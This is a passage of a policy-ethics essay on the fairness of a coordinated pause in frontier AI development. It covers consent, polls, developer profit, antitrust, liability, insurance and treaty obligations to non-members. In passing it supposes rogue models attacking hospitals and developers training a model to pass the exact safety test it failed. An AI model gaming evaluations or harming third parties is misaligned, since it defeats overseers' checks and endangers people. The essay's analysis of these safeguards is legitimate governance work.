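Sven Ove Hansson, who helped develop the three-party model, also starts from the individual, but with a right not to be exposed to risk. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), this right holds unless something overrides it. He answers the paralysis problem by allowing us to expose a person to risk if this is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. For example, other drivers endanger me, but I may also drive and endanger them, and we all benefit from being able to drive. He develops the idea in *The Ethics of Risk* (2013), where people can also exchange different kinds of risks and benefits.

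Hansson's standard is stricter than comparing total risks with total benefits, the usual method in risk analysis. It resembles the ethics of clinical trials, in which benefits to other people are not enough to justify a bad bargain for a participant. It is also stricter than ex ante contractualism, because a patient who is 0.3 points worse off under the pause loses from the exchange even if someone else has a larger complaint against full-speed development. The pause would meet the standard only if she got something back, such as better care that lowered her risk by more than 0.3 points.

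One might reply that Hansson is concerned with whole systems, and a single pause is only one part. If the world paused several times over the coming decades, a different group might lose each time while everyone became safer, so most people would come out ahead. This argument works well for a healthy person of thirty but poorly for someone already seriously ill, because she may not live to see a pause that leaves her better off.

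Drivers endanger one another, but hardly anyone outside a few companies could impose a similar risk on AI developers by training a frontier model. Outsiders might instead get a share of AI's benefits. A woman whose hospital uses AI to read her scans gets something for the 1.5 per cent risk that remains after the pause, though it may not be enough. A farmer with no internet connection and no clinic nearby bears the same risk for almost nothing. The pause lowers his risk by half a percentage point compared with full-speed development, but the exchange is still unfair to him by Hansson's standard.

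### Four kinds of consent

Nobody can get actual consent to the risks of a pause from 8 billion people. If everyone did consent, nobody would need to work out whose complaint was strongest.

Consent to a risk can also lapse. Frances Kamm, one of the philosophers Fried discusses, imagines a town that lets its ambulances speed because this saves five patients for every pedestrian killed. Kamm thinks the town may do this, since the policy improves everyone's prospects. But she thinks it would be wrong to arrange for drivers never to brake for a pedestrian in the road, even if the five patients would die as a result of braking. By then the pedestrian has no reason to accept the risk, and her earlier agreement doesn't bind her.

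A patient might welcome a pause in January and learn in March that she needs the delayed treatment. On Kamm's view, the developers could not simply remind her that she had welcomed the pause. They should have some way to reconsider, perhaps by letting her doctors finish a specific research project. Fried finds it arbitrary that the answer should depend on when we ask. As she puts it, Jane is still Jane after she learns that she is the unlucky one, and we need a further argument for listening to the later Jane instead of the earlier one. A procedure for exceptions is sensible on either view, since it gives the patient some recourse without undoing the pause for everyone else.

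Tacit consent is the agreement people supposedly give through their conduct, for example by staying in a country and using its roads. In the eighteenth century, David Hume compared this to saying that a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's rule by not jumping into the sea. The comparison fits a worldwide danger even better, because no one can escape it by moving elsewhere. People who use AI products may tacitly accept some of the risks of using them. But giving up the products would not protect them from a catastrophe, so using them can hardly count as consent to that risk.

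Hypothetical consent is what people would agree to if asked under suitable conditions. Most of the argument is about which conditions are suitable. A woman who doesn't know whether she will need the treatment would probably accept the invented pause, but might refuse it after her diagnosis. Scanlon avoids some of this difficulty by asking which objections are reasonable, not what people would agree to. His theory is therefore about justification, and a developer whose pause passed his test would mislead people by saying that the patients had consented to it.

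Consent through representatives is the most practical kind. A parliament can hear from patients, examine secret evidence and reverse its decisions, and voters can remove it. The value of its consent depends partly on whether people trust it. Across 25 countries, Pew Research Center found that a median of 55 per cent of adults had at least some trust in their own country to regulate AI, ranging from 22 per cent in Greece to 89 per cent in India. In the United States, 74 per cent of respondents to a March poll by Quinnipiac University (2026) said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI.

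Americans don't agree on who should act for them, either. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a December 2025 survey in which 28 per cent of voters chose the technology industry to oversee AI, 26 per cent state governments, 24 per cent Congress and 11 per cent the president. Nobody elected the industry, and a voluntary pause has only the industry's authority.

### The surgery analogy

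Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to a risky bypass operation for a patient with advanced heart disease. The right choice depends on how the patient feels about risk, how much he values years far in the future and whether a more skilful surgeon may soon be available. In a hospital, these are good reasons to let him decide, because he knows his own mind, the life at risk is his own, and the operation won't go ahead if he refuses.

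A launch of superintelligence would affect everyone at once, but people's interests in its timing differ. Suppose safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. By Bostrom's formula, someone who expects to live five more years should want the launch as soon as the risk falls below about 65 per cent, while someone who expects to live 60 more should wait until it reaches 13 per cent. If they were considering ordinary surgery, each could choose their own date, but a launch has a single date, so at least one of them would have to accept one that doesn't suit them.

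Bostrom has replied to a similar criticism that it can be useful to analyse a choice whoever makes it. That is true, and a doctor's advice is still useful to a patient who has no say. But the surgery analogy makes the gamble seem more acceptable than a calculation of life expectancy alone would, because we imagine a patient who has read and signed the consent form. Most people would object if a surgeon operated on him without asking, even if the operation improved his chances.

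Pauses raise the same difficulty, because postponing an operation on everyone overrides the patients who may die before it happens. Whether the surgeons operated or waited, they would have to give each patient reasons, and they would owe the most care to the patients their decision left worse off.

### What the polls show

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63 per cent said so in February 2026, while 19 per cent thought the pace about right and 2 per cent too slow. YouGov (2026) found that 71 per cent thought it too fast in early May, and a poll a few weeks later found that majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents agreed. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported similar results in October from the Associated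 Press and the research centre NORC, with 64 per cent saying too fast, 27 per cent about right and 8 per cent too slow.

People can think AI is moving too fast without wanting a pause. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), very few of the Americans YouGov surveyed in September wanted to stop AI completely, partly because they hoped for medical discoveries and wanted to stay ahead of China. A June survey of 1,007 likely voters, published in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), found that most preferred safety measures to either a ban or no rules. The Future of Life Institute found the strongest support for a pause, reporting in 2025 that 64 per cent of American adults wanted an immediate one on advanced AI until it is proven safe. However, the institute campaigns for pauses, and its question mentioned the safety people might gain but not what they might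 lose by waiting.

Surveys that include poorer countries have mostly asked about people's hopes and fears for AI instead of how fast it should be developed. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covered 25 countries, among them India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria. IT-Online reports that a median of 34 per cent were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, 16 per cent were more excited than concerned, and 42 per cent were equally concerned and excited. Only 12 per cent of Kenyans had heard or read a lot about AI, compared with 53 per cent of Japanese.

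People in poorer countries often expect a lot from AI. The Star's *Developing nations expect AI productivity boost soon, UN finds* (2025) reports on a United Nations survey. About 70 per cent of people in countries with low or medium human development expected AI to raise productivity, and two in three respondents expected to use it in education, health or work. In a 2026 survey of young people in ten African and South Asian countries, nearly 80 per cent expected it to improve their education (Stuff, 2026). They may also be worried. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) records that concern about AI rose by 14 percentage points in India between 2024 and 2025, the sharpest rise in any country surveyed, while excitement rose by two.

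Rodriguez begins her case for slowing down by noting that two thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast, then says that "the public wants to slow down". Americans make up about 4 per cent of the world's population. It is quite possible that most people elsewhere agree, but a survey about excitement or productivity can't establish that. Someone who expects AI to bring her village its first reliable medical advice might judge a six-month delay very differently from someone who expects it to take her job.

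Even if 64 per cent of people worldwide approved of a pause, the other 36 per cent would not have consented to it, and many of those who approved would be approving of a risk that falls on somebody else. A poll would also barely reflect the views of patients, who have the strongest complaint against the pause. In the invented case, only one person in 800 is a patient. If patients were equally common in the United States, a poll the size of the CBS News survey, with 2,051 adults, would probably include two or three of them. Their opposition could change the result by little more than a tenth of a percentage point, far less than the survey's margin of error of 2.5 points.

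Majority support still matters because it gives a government some authority to act and is evidence that ordinary people find the reasons for a pause convincing. Supporters of the 2025 open letter on superintelligence have good reason to want public agreement before anyone lifts the prohibition they ask for. But imposing the prohibition would also put some people at risk, including patients, who could fairly ask for public agreement before it began.

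A contractualist wouldn't let the patients settle the matter by a vote either. Even if all ten million opposed the pause, their reasons would matter to her. Those who objected to the extra 0.3 points of risk would have a real complaint, and the developers would have to show that others stood to lose more and that no gentler pause would be enough. The complaint would be much weaker if it came from patients who opposed the pause only because they owned shares in a chip company.

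## Does it matter that the developers who pause also profit?

Developers may have a financial reason to want a pause, just as a patient who owns shares in a chip company has a financial reason to oppose one. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and some of his critics think the companies would end up better off.

### What developers can gain

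If every leading developer stops for six months, the company in front will probably still be ahead when work resumes. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed to slow it. The company had just reported two profitable quarters and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf thinks every part of the plan benefits Anthropic. Karpf also believes Amodei is sincere about the danger, but notes that he was not worried enough to delay the share sale.

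A pause can also save money. PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption* quotes Maya Mikhailov, who runs Savvi AI. She says training a frontier model costs billions of dollars, while most business customers use far less than the full capacity of the advanced models. Developers can earn more by selling what they already have. Mikhailov also expects a slowdown to invite regulation that would burden Chinese models and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Both kinds of model undercut the leading companies' prices.

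The last gain is a better standing with investors. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both filed confidentially to go public in the summer of 2026, at valuations of a trillion dollars or more. John Bergmayer, a lawyer at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, told Clubic that companies sometimes hold back before a big listing because they are unsure whether the markets will approve.

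### What a pause costs them

Alaga and Schuett warn that a developer that pauses might also lose millions or even billions of dollars in revenue, weaken its market position and attract bad publicity. Its investors might threaten to leave, though they would have few better places to put their money if all the leading companies paused together. Minyang Jiang, chief strategy officer at Credibly, told PYMNTS that pulling back would mean losing ground to whoever kept going.

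Amodei says in his second essay that Anthropic has often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes this on his blog thezvi, thinks that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice and sometimes doesn't. Business Standard's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, SpaceXAI face lawsuit over 'AI slowdown pact'* (2026) reports that President Trump asked why the leaders of an industry would call for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Perhaps they want rules that would slow their rivals too.

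Whether a developer gains or loses depends mainly on what its rivals do. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer earns $10 billion every six months from existing models and spends $4 billion in that time on training the next one. If it pauses alone and half its customers leave, it loses $5 billion in sales and saves $4 billion, so it ends up $1 billion worse off. If its rivals pause as well, the customers have nowhere better to go. It might lose only the $1 billion of extra sales that a new model would have brought, and end up $3 billion better off. (The real saving would probably be smaller, because idle chips still cost money and the developer may only be postponing the training.)

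A developer that pauses alone gives better evidence that it takes the danger seriously than one that offers to pause if everyone else does. But the offer may be more useful, since rivals who keep developing can undo much of the good of pausing alone.

### Does a selfish motive make a pause wrong?

Suppose a ferry company cancels a crossing in a storm to save fuel because the boat is half empty. The passengers are as safe as if the manager had cancelled for their sake. It would be odd to say that the ferry should have sailed.

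Scanlon defends this view in *Moral Dimensions* (2008). He argues that whether an act is permissible depends on the reasons for and against it, and that the agent's intentions do not usually change those reasons. Someone deciding whether an act is permissible considers what it would do to other people, not her own motives. Her motives affect what the act means to others, including whether they should blame or thank her. The passengers have no complaint about the cancellation, even though they owe the ferry company no gratitude.

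Scanlon allows exceptions, such as acts that wrong someone because they are insincere. A man who pretends to be a woman's friend so that she will leave him something in her will wrongs her, however much she enjoys his visits. A developer that claims to be pausing for safety when it only wants to save money deceives people in a similar way, and a hospital that believes the claim might neglect its own defences. But the developer should put this right by telling the truth, which does not require it to restart training.

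Some philosophers give intentions more weight than Scanlon does and think it is especially bad to harm someone as a means to an end. But the developers in the invented case do not use the patients' deaths as a means to anything, since they would make the same money if the delayed treatment had arrived on time.

If a pause lowers everyone's risk, a greedy motive does not make it wrong. The motive still matters as evidence of what the company will do next, which Scanlon calls its predictive significance. A ferry company that cancels a trip in a storm because the boat is half empty may well sail in the next storm if the boat is full. A developer that paused to save money may resume as soon as training looks profitable, even if the safety work is unfinished.

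### Whose estimate of the danger to trust

Outsiders seldom know whether a pause lowers everyone's risk. They mostly rely on what developers tell them, and a developer that gains from a pause has a reason to exaggerate the danger.

Suppose that half of all proposed pauses would lower the risk, and that an independent assessor recommends 80 per cent of the pauses that would help and 20 per cent of those that wouldn't. Her recommendation raises the probability that a pause would help from 50 to 80 per cent. A developer that stands to gain recommends 95 per cent of the helpful pauses and 70 per cent of the useless ones, so its recommendation raises the probability only to about 58 per cent. The developer may be honest, but outsiders learn little from its recommendation because it would probably recommend even a useless pause. If the same developer advised against a pause, the probability would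 fall to about 14 per cent, so outsiders can learn much more when it speaks against its own interest.

A developer's interests can also change during a pause. It may gain from describing the danger as severe while the leading companies negotiate a joint halt, and from describing the repairs as finished once it is losing sales. Critics have mostly focused on the warnings of danger. Claims that the repairs are finished probably deserve more suspicion, because if they are wrong, outsiders face the danger the pause was meant to remove.

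Alaga and Schuett also consider outright manipulation. A leading developer might dishonestly trigger a pause to hold up its competitors, and one that had fallen behind might trigger one to catch up. Alaga and Schuett recommend transparent tests and protection for whistleblowers. Faking a dangerous result would probably require several teams to cooperate, so there would be a fair chance that someone would reveal it.

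Opponents of a slowdown have interests too, which are a reason to check their claims but not to assume that they are false. Clubic reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who sells AI models himself, thinks developers already have a strong incentive to fix their models' behaviour because customers won't buy a dangerous product. His argument overlooks people who are not customers, such as a hospital that somebody else's model attacks, but it would have this flaw whoever made it.

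If independent assessors confirm that a pause lowers everyone's risk, nobody needs to take the developers' word for it. It is still reasonable to distrust the developers on anything the assessors have not checked, such as how long the pause should last.

### Keeping the gain while others bear the risk

Suppose the developers exempt medical research, so that the pause lowers everyone's risk from 2.0 to 1.6 per cent, and that each of the three makes the $3 billion in the example above. Outsiders are safer than they would be without the pause, but they still face a 1.6 per cent risk of death, while the developers are together $9 billion richer.

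People outside the companies that built the dangerous models can fairly object that those companies now have money that could make people safer and are keeping it. Outsiders cannot say that this pause made them worse off, and it would not help them if the developers destroyed the $9 billion.

A developer's profit from a pause is no reason to oppose the pause, but it means the developer can no longer say it cannot afford to protect the people still exposed. Suppose the factory owner who halved the smoke over a village did so with a cleaner furnace that also burns less coal. Nobody would want the old furnace back, but a villager with a bad cough could fairly ask him to spend some of the savings on a filter.

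How strong a claim outsiders have to some of this profit depends partly on where the money comes from. If developers earn it by selling existing models for longer, and those sales keep outsiders in danger, outsiders have a strong claim to see some of it spent on their protection. Their claim to savings on training is weaker, because those savings don't endanger them in the same way. If the money comes from higher prices, customers may have the best claim to it.

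The fairness objection therefore still applies even if the pause lowers everyone's risk, but it is a reason to share the gain rather than to continue training. The objection is stronger in the original case, where the patients lose more from the delay than they gain in safety. In the three-party model's terms, the developers in that case decide and profit while other people bear the added risk.

### When rivals agree to slow down

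Competition law offers some protection against companies that profit by slowing down together, but it was written to protect customers, not everyone at risk. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or restrict output, without examining their effects. They judge others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harms.

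A court might see an agreement between companies to slow AI development as a restriction on output. According to Holland & Knight, much depends on the agreement's form. Agreeing to hold back capabilities looks far worse than jointly funding safety research while each company sets its own timetable.

The most awkward precedent is the Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*. The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to compete on price for projects. The society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to do cheap and dangerous work. The court rejected this defence. Under the rule of reason, courts judge an agreement by its effect on competition, and competitors cannot defend it by arguing that competition itself is harmful. An industry that believes competition is harmful can ask Congress for an exemption.

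Unlike a short pause, the engineers' ban had no end date, and it covered ordinary jobs as well as risky ones. But the companies may have to justify a pause by claiming that competition has become too dangerous, which is close to the claim the court refused to hear. Clubic reports a more favourable view from David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division. He argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output, and that the law protects restrictions that are secondary to a legitimate collaboration. Bergmayer thinks the companies have made a pause harder to defend by the way they have talked about it, when they could have spoken about developing common safety procedures, with slower releases as a consequence.

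Alaga and Schuett, who say they are not competition lawyers, found similar problems in Europe, where Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition. They suggest that developers pass warnings through an auditor, commit to pause independently, without discussing it, and leave their own plans out of warnings to one another about dangerous capabilities. In the United States, developers should also avoid any limit on prices or output that lets them profit, and should not retaliate against companies that refuse to join.

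This advice is sensible but makes a pause harder to coordinate, because a developer that cannot tell its rivals when it will resume cannot easily reassure them that it won't resume first.

Public statements carry some legal risk too. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on behalf of subscribers nationwide. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports that the alleged agreement took place largely in public, when Amodei published his first essay and leaders of the other three companies endorsed it the same day. The plaintiffs say the deal reduces the value of their subscriptions. They do not object to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that a judge refused in November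 to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the case. That ruling does not decide whether the companies made an illegal agreement.

The plaintiffs are complaining about a service they pay for. A farmer who has never bought an AI product has far more at stake in the safety of frontier models than in the price of a subscription, but competition law gives him little recourse and can even deter an agreement that would have protected him.

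Competition law can help outsiders when companies agree to do too little about safety. Carmakers that had worked together on cleaner exhausts agreed not to do better than the law required, and the European Commission fined them about a billion dollars. AI developers could similarly treat a shared safety standard as the most any of them would do.

### Exemptions proposed in 2026

Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported in October that AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow development together. Amodei had publicly asked for only a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin work on safety.

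The proposal that got furthest was narrower still. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators secured a limited antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*, the text came from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff. It would let companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to take their data, but an agreement to pause would need a broader exemption. Congress was still negotiating the final bill at the end of November.

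Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulations and an antitrust exemption, according to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He thinks the regulations would keep newcomers out and the exemption would let the established companies stop competing. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, made a similar objection.

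Other officials thought companies could cooperate on safety under existing law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division offered a meeting to any frontier laboratory with a concern. He also alluded to a 2014 policy statement that lets companies share technical information about cyber threats. That statement is a useful guide for companies that want to warn one another about dangerous models, but it does not settle whether they may agree on the pace of development or release dates.

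In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a group of antitrust experts about the problem. According to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most opposed an exemption but wanted official guidance. One thought the 1978 decision arguably stops regulators from weighing safety against competition. Others thought the ordinary rules could work, especially if officials reviewed proposed agreements promptly.

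Having officials review a pause agreement in advance would probably protect outsiders better than a general exemption. The companies would have to say what they planned to stop and for how long, and officials could refuse an agreement that went further than safety required. Ramos argues that the government itself should call for any pause, which would remove the suspicion that the industry is acting in its own interest. With a government order, the companies also wouldn't have to agree among themselves.

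### Protection and notice

Developers that profit from a pause owe the most to the people their existing models endanger. They would owe these people protection even if the pause lost them money, because they choose to keep the models running, but the profit makes that protection easier to pay for.

Ben Colman, who runs the fraud-detection company Reality Defender, told PYMNTS that new AI capabilities show up in fraud against banks' call centres roughly three to six months after their release. So a bank may still be facing new kinds of fraud five months into a pause. He says attackers adopt new tools within weeks, while defenders have to wait for their organisations to buy them. Developers could use a pause to offer those defenders tools and technical help immediately.

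In Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a group of organisations uses the company's Mythos model to find security flaws in critical infrastructure. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* objects that members got exclusive access to an early version of the model. A small hospital outside such a group remains exposed, and may be an easier target than its members. If a model is too dangerous to share widely, its developer can scan the hospital's systems itself and pass on the results.

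People also need prompt notice when something goes wrong. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the authorities. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software, and has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI suggests that legal uncertainty about what the duty covers may be partly to blame.

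An American bill would require only large military suppliers to tell the Defense Department about acute risks to national security within 72 hours (The Vanguard USA, *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act, a bill on the most powerful AI systems, would require developers to report safety incidents and publish information about their models (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). These duties would not be enough for a hospital whose records an AI agent has copied. The developer should tell the hospital directly as soon as it knows about the copying, even if it is still working out the cause.

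### Who should decide when to resume

The company that paused knows the most about its repairs and has the strongest financial reason to call them finished, so it should publish the conditions for ending the pause before the pause begins. Alaga and Schuett suggest that before a pause ends, the model should have to pass harder and more varied tests than those it failed. A developer that knows which test its model failed can train the model to pass that test without making it safer. They also advise keeping some test questions secret for this reason. The company can still publish the standard the model must meet without revealing every question.

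Someone other than the developer should then judge whether it has met the conditions. Amodei's embedded evaluators could do part of this, but Karpf doubts that they would stay independent. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Evaluators who earned a fifth of that would eventually apply for one, and matching the salaries would probably take money from Anthropic's own backers. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at Enron. Bank supervisors are in a stronger position because the government places them in the banks. Zvi Mowshowitz adds that developers have not given evaluators all the access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

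Chris Selland, a lecturer in entrepreneurship, told PYMNTS that independent evaluators would have to be knowledgeable, and that this ruled out government regulators. He prefers a body that the industry pays for and runs. Expertise is a problem for governments, but they can hire experts. It is much harder to make an industry body independent of the companies that run it.

A public judge also needs the power to block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed American framework under which government evaluators must test a model before release but cannot block it. If the evaluators miss their deadline, the developer may release the model anyway. The institute notes that because there are only about five frontier laboratories, government assessment could be faster and more independent than a new market of private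 assessors.

The FRONTIER Act would license independent assessors and let the commerce secretary suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of the bill's two main sponsors was still rewriting it at the end of November and might go ahead without the other.

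The best judge would be a public body with its own technical staff, perhaps funded by a levy on developers that no single company could withdraw. Its staff could agree not to work for those companies for a few years after leaving. The body would not be perfectly neutral, since a government may want its country's companies to win or be reluctant to end a pause that voters like. It should therefore publish its reasons so that scientists, patients and foreign governments can challenge them.

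### Paying through the courts

When a developer's model injures someone, the obvious remedy is a lawsuit. Amodei says in his second essay that new AI laws should not weaken this remedy. In his view, companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they obeyed a safety law.

This is a better offer than many industries have made. Hyperdimensional's *where we are headed part ii* observes that the United States has removed or severely limited the liability of providers of foundational technologies when other people misuse their products. But some risk remains even when a developer takes reasonable care, and a rule based on that standard would leave its victims with nothing. If developers had to pay whether or not they were careless, the cost would fall on the companies that profit from running the models.

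Even a strict rule works only if the company can pay. Suppose a developer with assets of $100 billion runs a 1 per cent risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can't pay more than it owns, so its expected payment is $1 billion. Its victims would recover a tenth of their losses at best. The company also has too little reason to be careful, because nine tenths of the expected damage falls on other people.

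Victims must also show who caused their loss. In most American civil cases this means showing that something is more likely than not. Suppose that, in the original invented case, two million of the ten million patients would have died during the period anyway, and the delay kills 80,000 more. Only about 4 per cent of the deaths are then due to the delay, so no family could show that it probably caused theirs. The developers would pay nothing for 80,000 deaths. (A family would also have to show that the developers had a legal duty to continue their research, which they usually would not have.)

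Courts have sometimes found a way round this problem. In 1980 the Supreme Court of California let women injured by a drug their mothers had taken recover damages without knowing which company had made the pills. Each manufacturer could pay in proportion to its market share. A court could divide the damage from AI-assisted fraud among developers in a similar way, although a company's share of sales may be a poor guide to its share of the fraud. For the patients, a fund that paid every family 4 per cent of its loss would pay out the right total, but most of the money would go to families whom the delay had not harmed.

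### Insurance and payment in advance

Compulsory insurance would help when companies cannot pay, because the insurer would still have money after the developer had gone bankrupt. The insurer could also charge less to a company with good safeguards. It might insist on inspecting those safeguards, which would give outsiders another check on the developer's claims.

Insurers can cover house fires because most houses do not burn down in the same year. A single fault in a widely used AI model could harm thousands of businesses at once, and an insurer that covered them all might fail. Insurers also lack the decades of accident data they would need to calculate a fair price. American nuclear operators face a similar difficulty. They carry private insurance and must contribute to a common pool after a serious accident, but the law also limits their total liability. A similar pool for AI would pay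 for more damage than one company could, and governments or victims would bear the rest.

Insurance would not make developers pay for the risk of extinction. An insurer that expects never to receive a claim has no reason to charge for the risk, so a developer with a 1.5 per cent chance of killing everyone would pay no more for it than one with no chance at all. Lawsuits would not work either, because nobody would be left to sue. Developers would therefore have to pay for this risk beforehand, preferably through measures that reduce it.

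The patients could also receive some compensation in advance. Suppose we value each expected death at $10 million, somewhat less than American agencies use when they assess safety rules. An extra 0.8 per cent risk of death would then be worth $80,000 per patient, or $800 billion for all ten million. The developers' $9 billion would provide $900 each, about 1 per cent of that amount, which would buy some useful care but fall far short of full compensation.

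If everyone the pause made safer shared the $800 billion cost, they would pay an average of $100 each. Many people could not afford that, so richer countries would have to pay more, probably through taxes. The developers should contribute first, since they built the models and made money from the pause. But taxpayers would have to provide nearly all the compensation, and their governments would need to agree to this before the pause began.

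## May a treaty pause burden countries that did not join it?

Governments that signed a pause treaty could agree among themselves who should bear its harms, but they could not consent on behalf of countries that did not join. One such country might keep training frontier models, while another might have no frontier developers and still lose the ability to buy advanced chips. Treaty members may have good reason to put pressure on a country that trains dangerous models, but it is harder to justify burdening a country that has never trained any.

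### Treaties and third states

Under Article 34 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a treaty creates no obligations or rights for a state that has not joined it (a "third state") unless that state consents. The state must accept an obligation expressly and in writing (Article 35), but members may presume that it accepts a right unless it indicates otherwise (Article 36). If the United States and China agreed to stop frontier training for six months, India could continue without breaking their treaty. *Article 34*, a chapter in a scholarly commentary on the convention, traces the rule to the sovereignty and independence of states, but adds that the rule is not absolute.

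Under Article 38, a treaty rule can still come to bind third states if it becomes customary law, which happens when states generally follow it and believe that the law requires them to. A state that persistently objects while the custom is forming can usually avoid being bound. Custom also tends to take years to form, so a six-month pause would end long before it became customary law.

The United Nations Security Council can act much faster. In 2004 it required every state, including those that had never joined the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, to pass laws to keep those weapons away from terrorists. It could order a halt to frontier training in the same way, unless one of its five permanent members vetoed it. Most countries bound by the order would have had no vote on it.

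Treaty members would most likely use trade to put pressure on countries that did not join, because states are mostly free to choose their trading partners. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the United States had not broken the general rule against intervention by cutting off trade with Nicaragua, although it had broken a treaty between the two countries. Members of the World Trade Organization have promised not to ban most exports, but an exception for essential security interests gives them considerable freedom to impose such bans.

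The 1987 Montreal Protocol shows how a treaty can use trade pressure fairly. Its members restricted trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with countries outside the treaty, but they could exempt an outsider that met the treaty's limits on those chemicals, so a country could avoid the burden without joining. Poorer members got ten extra years to comply and later a fund to help them pay for it. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

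### The duty not to harm other countries

States also have duties that do not depend on any treaty. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after mines in its waters damaged two British warships, because a state may not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, later set out a more detailed duty in its *Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001). The preamble says that a state's freedom to permit activities on its territory "is not unlimited".

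The 2001 draft articles cover harm to people, property or the environment in another state, whether or not the two states share a border. The state where a risky activity takes place must take all appropriate measures to prevent significant harm abroad, or at least minimise the risk. A low probability is enough if the harm would be disastrous, so a training run with a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone would seem to qualify easily.

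However, the draft articles never became a treaty, and they apply only to harm from an activity's physical consequences. They would probably cover the harm if a rogue model shut down the ventilators in a foreign hospital, but if it copied the hospital's records, a lawyer could argue that the consequences weren't physical.

The International Court of Justice addressed a similar question in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. It held that every state, including those outside the climate treaties, has a duty under customary international law to prevent significant harm to the environment. A non-member that cooperates as fully as a member may be able to fulfil its duty that way, but one that does not must show that its own policies fulfil it.

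By the same reasoning, a country outside a pause treaty would have to show that it controlled the danger about as well as the members did, but it would not have to stop training on the date they chose. If it could not show this, it might have to stop a particular training run. But the court's opinion was not binding, and it was about the environment. The judges could rely on a strong scientific consensus, and there is no such consensus about the danger from AI.

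The duty also applies to the members. When two states balance their interests under the draft articles, one factor is the standard the complaining state applies to similar activities at home. The United States could hardly demand that Brazil halt a kind of training that American companies were still doing. A treaty pause would strengthen the American position, because the United States would be asking Brazil to do no more than it had done itself.

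### Claims against countries that pause badly

An outsider could use the same duty against the members if they ran a pause carelessly. Its best claim would concern the risk that remains from models left in use. Under the draft articles, a state should assess a dangerous activity before authorising it, notify the states it may affect and consult them. If an American model broke into a foreign health service during the pause, the United States would have to explain what care it had taken. (This is not far-fetched, given the breach of an Australian government health portal in June 2026.)

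A claim about shifted risk would be weaker. If customers moved to a careless company in a country that had not paused, and the company's model did damage abroad, the duty would fall first on the country where the company operates.

The law gives the least protection to those harmed by delay. The commission's commentary on the draft articles explains that they exclude harm caused by states' economic and social policies. A poor country that lost access to a new diagnostic tool would therefore have no claim under them, even if people died as a result. The loss would still matter morally, but the country would have to negotiate protection against it before the pause began.

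### A draft treaty and its hold-outs

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, has published an unusually detailed plan for dealing with non-members. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs using more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic calculations that computers perform. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times that number.

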